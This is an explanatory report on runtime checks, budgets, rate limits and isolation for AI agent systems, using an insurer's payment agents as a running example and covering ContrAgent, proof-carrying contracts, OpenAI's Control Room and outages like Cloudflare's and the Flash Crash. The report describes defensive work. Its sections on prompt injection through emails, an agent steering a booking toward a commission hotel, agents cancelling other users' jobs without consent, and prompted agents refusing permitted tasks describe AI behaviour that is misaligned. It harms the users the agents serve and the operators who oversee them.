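Someone still has to turn the insurer's written policy into rules. ContrAgent can use a language model to draft them and then translate them back into plain English for a person to review. It also checks for conflicting rules, such as one that allows at most five calls to a tool and another that requires more than seven.

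### ContrAgent's results on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, using models that are now old. Two of the three authors have a stake in the results because they are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

Only one of the benchmarks, SOPBench, tested ContrAgent on agents as they worked. SOPBench asks agents to follow written procedures in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a hotel. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly did not carry out. The agents ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per setting:

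| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The median check took about 0.1 milliseconds per call. Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent safer, but it also made the agent refuse many tasks that the procedure allowed, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. However, ContrAgent could not make the weaker agent more competent, and success fell to 68%.

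The rules did worse on recordings of earlier SOPBench runs, catching about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the rules did not cover. The 98% in the live test therefore does not reliably show how much of a procedure such rules capture.

AgentDojo tests whether text that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page can steer an agent. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 22 models to test ContrAgent, which blocked calls with outside effects if their target, such as a recipient, came from a tool's output instead of the user and did not belong to the task. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly interfered with 0.8% of harmless tasks.

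Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other defences using GPT-4o and AgentDojo's main attack:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | None |
| Trained classifier | 7.95% | 41.9% | About 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | About 500 ms |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |

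The tool-removing model stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and completed at least as many harmless tasks, so ContrAgent's advantage was speed. ContrAgent's list of legitimate targets also came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and the insurer would have no such help. Another version let only 0.79% of attacks through, but it had learned its rules from the same attacks.

In the R-Judge benchmark, an evaluator reads 571 records of agents at work and identifies the unsafe ones. ContrAgent scored 91.8% on F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of unsafe records it found. GPT-4o scored 74.4% and people about 89%. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model as a judge, did better than ContrAgent. ContrAgent took a median of 0.04 milliseconds to check a record.

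The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, normally scores a customer-service agent only on whether the final database is correct. Claude 3.7 reached the correct result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. ContrAgent found that on every one of these tasks, the model broke a written rule in at least one attempt. In nearly all its successful conversations, the model broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that ban, it reached the correct result and broke no other rule in all four attempts on 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks. The median check took about 0.6 milliseconds per call.

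### Triggers and proofs

AgentSpec, an earlier system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses a simpler kind of rule. Xiao and colleagues describe its rules as a combination of a triggering event, tests on the current context and an enforcement action. For example, when the agent proposes a payment, the insurer's rule could check whether the amount exceeds $10,000 and, if so, block it. Such a rule is easy to read and change. A rule enforcing "approval before payment" would require the context to include a record of the approval, whereas ContrAgent stores the approval in the automaton's state.

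Both systems need someone to decide beforehand which calls to forbid, which can be harder than deciding which outcomes to prevent. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of a self-driving car. A crash is easy to define, but it is much harder to list every situation in which accelerating would lead to one. Under their method, the parties specify what must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each action will keep it true:

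1. The parties write a contract in a precise formal language and describe what each tool can do.
2. The agent proposes a tool call and supplies a proof with it.
3. A program called the Airlock works out exactly what the agent has to prove, using the contract, the tool descriptions and what the agent can see.
4. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, it returns the reason, and the agent can try again.

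Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The agent therefore finds the proof, and the trusted program that checks it can stay small.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so its agent tries to book a room there for €260. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent cannot prove that it meets the minimum, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating twice, and the hotel gets a 5 both times. The agent then proposes a €900 room at a hotel rated 8. It can prove that the price is within the budget and the rating meets the minimum,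 so the booking goes through.

The contract can also protect the agency. The Airlock holds a €300 fee and releases it to the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, so the family cannot withhold it then. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the Airlock refunds the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, and they checked the proof in Lean, a proof language. The proof does not establish that the contract expresses what the parties wanted. The proof also depends on facts that the Airlock cannot check. For example, the hotel ratings come from a language model that both parties choose when they sign, and under the contract its ratings count as true. If the model gives a bad hotel an 8, the agent can correctly prove that the booking is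 allowed.

All three methods rely on assumptions:

| Method | A call runs if | The limit holds only if |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No triggered rule blocks it | The rules cover every event that matters, and the context contains the facts they test |
| ContrAgent | It would not permanently break a rule | The harness reports every call and result faithfully, and the rules match the policy |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The Airlock accepts a proof that the contract will hold | The tools behave as described, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock |

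A proof adds little for the insurer's $10,000 ceiling, since a program can compare two numbers directly. Proofs are more useful when many different sequences of actions are acceptable and nobody wants to list them. Their usefulness will then depend on how often and how quickly agents can find proofs for harmless actions.

### Agents that serve different users

The insurer's agents all work for one company, but agents that share a calendar or a budget may each serve a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this arrangement by testing five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue of code changes, a clinic's calendar or a group order. In each scenario, either one agent served everyone or each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to exchange messages.

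Teams did worse than a single agent in all four environments, even when they could exchange messages. The table gives the results for the two Claude models:

| Shared resource and measure | Model | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best achievable value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
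| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did, and the team's messages often arrived too late. Across four models, the team sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%.

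Paliskara and colleagues then added an action check that blocked an order until the agent had read all its waiting messages. Like "approval before payment", this rule makes one event a condition for another. They reran orders that had previously failed and counted how many now honoured the request:

| Change before the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
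| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many failed orders succeeded when rerun without any changes, so the benefit of the check is its improvement over a plain rerun, which was about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Restricting who could place the order made almost no difference. Written rules against ordering early and overriding other users helped the Claude teams, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent.

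Action checks suit this failure because the agents acted too soon. In the clinic, the agents often failed to act. They offered urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list, even though they could have moved a routine appointment. Instructions worked well here, raising success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The prompt told agents not to substitute alternatives for a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Both teams then did better than the single agent, which had not received these instructions.

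Inaction was also a problem for the computing budget. With four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at all during the run, but with sixteen, only 10% did. Checks that block bad actions cannot make an idle agent start work. ContrAgent's reminders about pending duties might help, but an agent can ignore them.

Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, more than most researchers can afford. The scenarios are simulations designed to create shortages, so the gaps between teams and single agents may be smaller where there is enough for everyone.

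### Harm that passes the checks

A check can enforce only what its tests can express. ContrAgent can test the name of a tool and the amount of a payment, but not whether a letter to a claimant is misleading. The unsafe R-Judge records it missed were harmful because of their meaning, not which tools the agent called or in what order. A language model can assess meaning, but it is slower and may give different verdicts on the same case. The insurer could use ContrAgent to check every payment and a language model to review only the letters.

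Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign that Anderson describes. The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a customer submits a claim twice and the insurer assigns the copies to two payment agents. Each agent obtains an approval and pays $6,000. Each session's automaton records only one approved payment, so neither blocks the payment. The insurer can prevent this by storing the automaton's state under the policy number and incident date at the payment service, which handles all the agents' payments. Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across several agents to future work.

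### Useful work that checks block

Strict checks can also do harm. If a check wrongly blocks 0.8% of valid payments, 24 of the 3,000 customers with hailstorm claims have to wait for their money. The ban on writing to a customer and calling a tool in the same turn would have interrupted nearly every successful conversation that Claude 3.7 had in τ²-bench. An agent may also give up after a block. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent gave the agent the reason for a block and let it retry, but the agent sometimes didn't, and the success rate fell from 90% to 83%.

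A check can also protect one person at the expense of the group. When agents shared a computing budget, those running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. Requiring the owner's consent for every cancellation would let users keep control of their jobs, but the group might complete less valuable work. Opus 5 never interfered and still achieved better results than the other Claude model, so protecting users' jobs does not always conflict with completing valuable work.

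### OpenAI's central stop

An operator may also need to stop an agent altogether, for example when the checks miss something. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release, including isolated environments, blocking and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

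Control Room stops a job by withdrawing its permission to use the model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the authorisation system temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

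If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This prevents a fault from leaving the jobs running with no way to stop them, but one fault can halt a great deal of research because Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI can probably tolerate such a pause more easily than the insurer could, since a pause there would stop payments to all the insurer's customers. OpenAI has separate ways to shut down its public services.

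A stop that takes 35 seconds can be too slow for a payment system. At 100 requests per second, the insurer's agents could send 3,500 payments in that time, and the 35 seconds begin only after a person or program decides to intervene. In the hailstorm example, all the losses from the misplaced decimal point occurred within 30 seconds. The payment agent's automaton would have allowed the payments, because each $9,000 payment was approved, below the ceiling and the only one on its claim. A cap on total payments per hour could have stopped the losses much earlier.

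## Budgets, rate limits and isolation

A budget is a fixed amount of a resource, such as money, time, requests or computation, that a component or group may use. A cap on total payments per hour is one example. Budgets address harm that checks on single messages miss, because components can harm one another by exhausting a shared resource even when every message between them is correct.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a group of servers with 1,000 worker threads, each of which handles one request at a time. The servers receive 1,000 requests per second and need a tenth of a second for each, so about 100 threads are busy. Then some stored data becomes unavailable, and 5% of requests never get an answer. Each of these occupies a thread until a 100-second deadline expires. Together they would need 5,000 threads, five times as many as exist. As a result, about 80% of all requests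 fail, most of which had nothing to do with the missing data.

### Token buckets

A rate limit is a budget that refills over time, and the usual way to build one is a token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty does not pass. In any period of *t* seconds, the number of requests that pass is therefore at most:

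*b* + *rt*

The bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the period starts and gains at most *rt* during the period. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) applies the same rule to bytes of internet traffic.

Suppose the insurer sets *r* = 100 per second and *b* = 200 for its payment service. At most 200 + 100 × 10 = 1,200 requests can pass in ten seconds. In the hailstorm, the 50 payment agents send 150 requests per second, which drains a full bucket by 50 tokens per second and empties it after four seconds. From then on, 100 requests pass each second. Of the 1,500 requests the agents send in ten seconds, 1,200 pass.

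The service can drop the other 300, delay them until tokens are available, or mark them for lower priority, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains. Delay suits valid claims as long as the queue stays short.

The size of the bucket also limits how long accepted requests wait. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) uses the result that a service working at rate *R* delays such traffic by at most *b*/*R*, provided that *R* is at least *r*. The payment service handles 100 requests per second, so a burst of 200 waits at most two seconds. However, Wroclawski warns that if the service works only as fast as tokens arrive, the queue left by a burst may never clear. The insurer could set *r* to 90 instead, which would leave the service ten requests per second to spare, enough to clear a queue of 200 in 20 seconds.

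The insurer could also give each of the 50 agents its own bucket, with two tokens per second and room for four. The totals are the same, but other agents can't use an idle agent's tokens. A shared bucket lets them, but one overactive agent can then take every token. Separate buckets would also have contained the flood of requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

A bucket can limit dollars as well as requests. Suppose the insurer allows $400,000 at once and adds $600,000 per hour, so that no more than $1 million can leave in any hour. When the misplaced decimal point turns $900 payments into $9,000 ones, only 45 payments go out in the first thirty seconds, and the insurer overpays by $364,500 instead of $24.3 million. But the same limit would also delay correct payments after the storm. Three thousand of them come to $2.7 million, so the last customer would wait almost four hours unless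 an employee raised the limit.

### Congestion collapse and back-off

A fixed rate works when somebody knows how much the shared resource can handle. A computer sending data across the internet does not have that information, because the capacity available to it depends on everyone else's traffic.

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This was the first of a series of "congestion collapses." In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) traced the problem largely to how computers retransmitted data. A sender splits data into packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge each one. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer expires, it sends the packet again. On a busy network, many packets are late but not lost, so senders fill the network with duplicates when it has the least room for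 them. In one of Jacobson's test recordings, the connection used 35% of the available bandwidth for new data and wasted the rest on packets it had already sent.

Under Jacobson's remedy, each sender estimates the capacity for itself. It keeps a window, the number of packets it may have in transit. The window starts at one packet and roughly doubles on each round trip, a phase Jacobson calls slow start. Once the window is near the limit, the sender adds only about one packet per round trip. It treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and halves the window.

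The window grows slowly and shrinks sharply because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. Jacobson found that increasing the window by a constant factor would make traffic oscillate wildly. In that test, slow start alone raised the useful data rate from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second.

The same rule makes shares more equal over time. Suppose two senders use 80 and 20 units of a link that can carry 100. Congestion makes both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then adds 25 before the link fills again, which gives 65 and 35. The difference has fallen from 60 to 30, and it halves again in the next round.

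Jacobson also had senders wait longer after each failed attempt, which engineers call exponential back-off. Programs that call cloud services now do the same. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula that Amazon's cloud business uses in its client software:

delay = random number from 0 to 1 × min(20 seconds, base × 2ⁿ)

Here *n* is 0 for the first retry and increases by one with each further retry. The base is 50 milliseconds after a temporary fault and one second after the service refuses a request because of too much traffic. The random factor, known as jitter, prevents clients that failed together from all retrying at the same instant.

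Jacobson's rule works only if senders follow it. A program that never halves its window takes capacity from those that do, like the firm that doubled its request rate while nine others held back. The insurer can build back-off into all 50 of its payment agents, but not into a repair company's agents.

### How retries multiply

A retry by one component can set off retries by others. Suppose the insurer's assessment agent, payment agent and payment service each make up to four attempts, and the payment service is calling an overloaded bank. For every attempt by the assessment agent, the payment agent makes four, and for each of those the payment service makes four. One claim can therefore result in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the bank, and 3,000 claims can result in 192,000.

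Google uses the same numbers for a database beneath three layers of software. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a deeper system, in which three tries at each of five layers multiply the load by 243. It usually recommends retrying at only one layer, although a retry from the top repeats work that the lower layers had already finished.

Another remedy is a budget for retries. Google suggests, for example, allowing a server process 60 retries per minute and not retrying any failures beyond that. AWS uses a token bucket in a version of its client software that is currently opt-in. Each client starts with 500 tokens. A retry after a temporary fault uses 14 tokens, and a retry after a request is refused because of excess traffic uses five. A request that succeeds at the first attempt adds one token, and a successful retry returns the tokens it used.

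In normal operation, the bucket stays full and has no effect. If temporary faults stay above roughly 22%, the bucket empties and the client reports errors immediately instead of retrying. The bucket never blocks a first attempt, so the service still receives the ordinary load.

Payments also need a safeguard against being sent twice. If the payment agent gets no answer, the service may have failed before or after it sent the money, and a retry after the money was sent pays the customer again. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends making such requests idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. The insurer can do this by giving each payment a unique number and having the service ignore requests for payments it has already made.

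### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded after the extra traffic stops, because something inside the system keeps the overload going.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate the simplest case. A server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients normally send 30. Clients resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps.

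After a brief surge, the server can work off its queue because it has capacity for five extra requests per step. But if the surge leaves more than 140 requests waiting, over four steps of work, each new request waits so long that the client sends it at least twice. The server then receives 60 messages per step although clients have only 30 new requests, and the queue grows. It also spends part of its capacity answering requests it has already served. Even cutting new requests to 20 per step would leave it with 40 messages per step, still more than it can handle.

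Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to the interaction between components. During a surge, the client resends requests that seem lost, and the server works through its queue. Either reaction would restore order on its own, but each makes the other's problem worse. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that changing the order of work is a better remedy in this case than turning traffic away, as operators usually do. If the server puts first attempts in a separate queue and handles them before any retries, the failure can't sustain itself. Exponential back-off also prevents it but makes clients wait longer.

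Systems often run close to this kind of failure because doing so is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 per second. If a restart empties the cache at full load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle and may be too slow to refill the cache.

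Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators directly reduced the load in more than 55% of cases. Many reports left out details, so the researchers sometimes had to judge whether a failure was metastable. Companies also tend to publish reports only on serious outages, so the survey is of little use for estimating how often systems recover from the same trigger without trouble.

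The AWS outage of October 2025 included such a failure. After the DynamoDB database returned at 2:25 a.m., the system that re-registers Amazon's physical servers remained in what AWS calls congestive collapse, for which the engineers had no established procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had registered every server again. They began relaxing the limits on customers' requests only at 11:23 a.m. AWS has since announced a test of this recovery process and a rate limit based on queue length.

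A limit based on the queue addresses a weakness of fixed rate limits. Google notes that a fixed limit is often set without regard to a service's health, so it may fail to stop a collapse that has already begun. In its example, servers that normally handle 10,000 requests per second start crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the rest can restart safely, so a fixed limit of 10,000 would be ten times too high.

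### Software circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a component from calling a service that keeps failing. Stock exchanges use the same name for trading halts. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a program that sits between the caller and the service and has three states:

- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. Too many failures within a set time open it.
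- **Open:** The breaker rejects every request immediately, which gives the service time to recover. A timer starts.
- **Half-open:** Once the timer expires, the breaker lets a trial request through. Success closes the breaker again, and failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

The insurer's payment agents could have a breaker that opens after 20 failed calls to the bank in ten seconds and tries again after thirty seconds. The bank would then receive one trial request every thirty seconds from each breaker instead of a stream of retries.

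Breakers can make a partial failure worse. If the bank cannot reach one group of accounts, enough failures may open the breaker and block payments to everyone else. The Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers switch a system abruptly between two modes, which makes it hard to test and can prolong recovery. It recommends limiting retries with a token bucket instead.

In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, compared the two methods in a simulation. It used a milder breaker that stops retries but still lets first attempts through. With 100 clients, the breaker tripped at about half the intended failure rate, because each client estimated the failure rate from its own few requests. Brooker then divided the same traffic among up to 1,000 clients. The breakers tripped so early that clients hardly retried, while the token buckets emptied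 so slowly that clients retried almost without limit.

The insurer's 50 payment agents face the same problem, because each handles only a fiftieth of the traffic. They could share one count of failures, though Brooker warns that sharing information makes a system much more complex. The simulated service failed at random, never from overload, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at preventing a metastable failure.

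### Budgets that agents pass on

AI agents can also waste resources by talking to one another. *Agent Contracts* describes a research system of four agents that had no budget and no stopping condition. In late 2025, two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

The framework in *Agent Contracts* defines a contract for an agent as seven parts, *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). The insurer's assessment agent might have this one:

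| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Acceptable input | A complete handoff from the triage agent |
| *O* | Form and minimum quality of the output | An amount owed, with reasons |
| *S* | Skills and tools the agent may use | Document reader and policy search, but no payments |
| *R* | Budget for each resource | 40,000 tokens and six searches |
| *T* | Start time and duration | Ten minutes from the start |
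| Φ | Weighted success criteria | All documents examined, amount within the policy |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | Any budget used up, time expired or an employee cancels |

An agent may divide its task among sub-agents and give each its own contract. Under a conservation law, the sub-agents' combined budget for each resource cannot exceed the parent's. If a sub-agent delegates in turn, its helpers' budgets come out of its own, so adding agents does not change the planned total.

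Suppose the insurer allows 100,000 tokens for a complicated fire claim. The parent agent keeps 10% in reserve, at the low end of the 10–15% that *Agent Contracts* suggests, and divides the other 90,000 among three sub-agents in the ratio 3:2:1, according to how hard it expects their tasks to be:

| | Budget | Tokens used | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | | 10,000 |
| Document agent | 45,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 |
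| Repair-cost agent | 30,000 | 42,000 | 8,000 |
| Report agent | 15,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 |

The document agent finishes under budget and returns 10,000 tokens to the reserve, which lets the parent grant the repair-cost agent 12,000 more. The whole task uses 92,000 tokens.

The law limits budgets more reliably than actual token use, because the monitor receives a model's token count only after each call ends. It can block the next call but cannot interrupt one that is using too many tokens. In one of the experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. A 16,000-token overrun by the repair-cost agent would exceed the insurer's initial reserve of 10,000. The insurer could reduce the risk by capping the length of each response and refusing any call that could use more tokens than remain in the budget.

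*Agent Contracts* reports four experiments, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, which are now old models:

| Task | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 coding problems, with one agent writing and another reviewing | Contract or none | 90% fewer tokens with contracts, and 52.9% of problems solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research topics, with three agents in a chain | Contract or none | Allocated budgets never exceeded the total, and the monitor stopped one runaway agent |
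| 50 logic puzzles | Three levels of time and reasoning | 70% solved at the lowest level and 86% at the highest |
| 24 urgent public messages | Contract or none | 23% fewer tokens with contracts, with no significant difference in quality |

The 90% reduction in token use comes mostly from preventing a few very long runs. Without contracts, the average coding problem took 34,606 tokens, but the standard deviation was about 73,000, so typical runs must have used far fewer tokens than the worst ones. The contracts also limited agents to three rounds of revision instead of six and gave them regular updates on their remaining budget. The experiment can't separate the effects of these measures, and a simple limit on rounds might have achieved much of the reduction.

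The contracts may also have reduced the number of correct answers. Agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without. The difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. In the research experiment, a program checked that the budgets added up before work began, so the absence of violations shows that the program worked, but not whether the budgets were well chosen.

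### Partitions and bulkheads

A budget limits how much of a resource one component can use, but it does not guarantee that the resource will be available when another component needs it. Isolation guarantees this by reserving part of the resource for each component.

Aircraft use a strict form of isolation. Several programs may share one onboard computer, and a fault in the cabin display must not delay the flight controls. Under ARINC 653, an aviation standard for the operating systems of such computers, programs run in separate partitions. Each partition has its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks writes outside it. A fixed, repeating schedule gives each partition its own slices of processor time.

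Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and gives 50 to the flight controls, 30 to the display and 20 to a maintenance log. If a fault puts the display program into an endless loop, the operating system still takes the processor away after 30 milliseconds, and the flight controls start on time. Engineers can establish that they will start on time without knowing what might go wrong in the display program. However, this schedule can waste processor time, because the flight controls cannot use the display's 30 milliseconds even when the display program is idle.

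Cloud engineers use a looser version called a bulkhead, after the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. arc42's *Circuit Breaker* gives the example of a separate pool of threads for each service that a component calls. Google suggests letting any one client occupy at most 25% of the threads. A similar cap on requests for the missing data would have kept the servers in Google's earlier example working. The stuck requests could have held at most 250 of the 1,000 threads, leaving 750 for the healthy requests, which needed only 95. A deadline of one second instead of 100 would also have worked, because the stuck requests would have occupied only about 50 threads.

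The insurer could reserve 20 of its 100 payment requests per second for families who have lost their homes. A surge in claims for dented cars could not then delay payments to those families, but on quiet days some of the reserved capacity would go unused.

Isolation fails if the separated components still share something that matters. The programs that caused the AWS outage of October 2025 ran independently in three data-centre zones, so that trouble in one zone would not affect the others. But all three wrote to the same address records, which allowed a race between two of them. The race left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all three from applying a new address plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans.

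AWS's programs did have a rule meant to prevent this, which required a plan to be newer than the one it replaced. The slow copy checked the rule before it started, but the result was out of date by the time it wrote its plan. A payment agent that reads the remaining budget and then pays can fail in the same way. If two agents both read that $10,000 remains and each pays $8,000, they overspend by $6,000. The payment service has to check the budget and deduct the money in one indivisible step.

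### When reaching a limit causes the failure

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 because of how its software responded to a limit. On November 18, 2025, many of those sites showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a program that estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The program reads the list of traits its model uses, called features, from a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. Engineers had set a maximum of 200 features to limit memory use, and the file normally contained about 60.

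That morning, a change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows, and the list grew past 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software could not handle the resulting error and crashed. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people.

The limit kept the oversized list out of memory and was generous, at more than three times normal use. But the software had no safe response to reaching the limit. It could have rejected the new file and kept using the previous one, much as the Black-Box Simplex monitor falls back on its last approved plan. Engineers eventually did this by hand, redistributing an earlier file to restore service.

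The outage was also hard to diagnose because at first only some parts of the database produced bad files. The network failed and recovered as good and bad versions alternated, so the team suspected an attack. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts, made larger by retries, slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of another hour. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from outside, add more switches for turning off individual features, and stop error reports from overloading its machines.

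The insurer needs to decide what happens when its payments reach the hourly limit. If the payment service crashes, it also stops the payments already under way. If it returns a generic error, 50 agents will start retrying. A safer design keeps the excess payments in a queue, alerts an employee and returns a specific code that means agents should wait.

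## Trading halts and pre-trade limits in financial markets

The insurer can cap its payment agents because it owns all of them, but the trading programs on a stock exchange belong to rival firms, and one firm may profit from another's mistake. Regulators and exchanges still impose common limits on all of them. A halt, which exchanges call a circuit breaker, stops trading for everyone when a price moves too far. A pre-trade limit blocks one firm's orders before they reach the exchange. Most current US limits date from the years after the Flash Crash of 2010.

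### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash jointly with the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staffs released the findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

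The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

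High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the program sells 18,000, even though no new investor is buying.

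The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. In the roughly 15 seconds before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%. Buy orders had fallen to $58 million. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

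The pause did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved beyond a threshold, and the sudden fall stopped many of them at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Some sell orders met only stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the market that some firms post to meet a duty to quote continuously. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

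Pausing was a sensible fallback for each firm, but the combined pauses left the market without buyers, much as Waymo's cars overloaded their remote assistants when they all sent requests for help at once. A market-wide halt avoids this by stopping buyers and sellers together.

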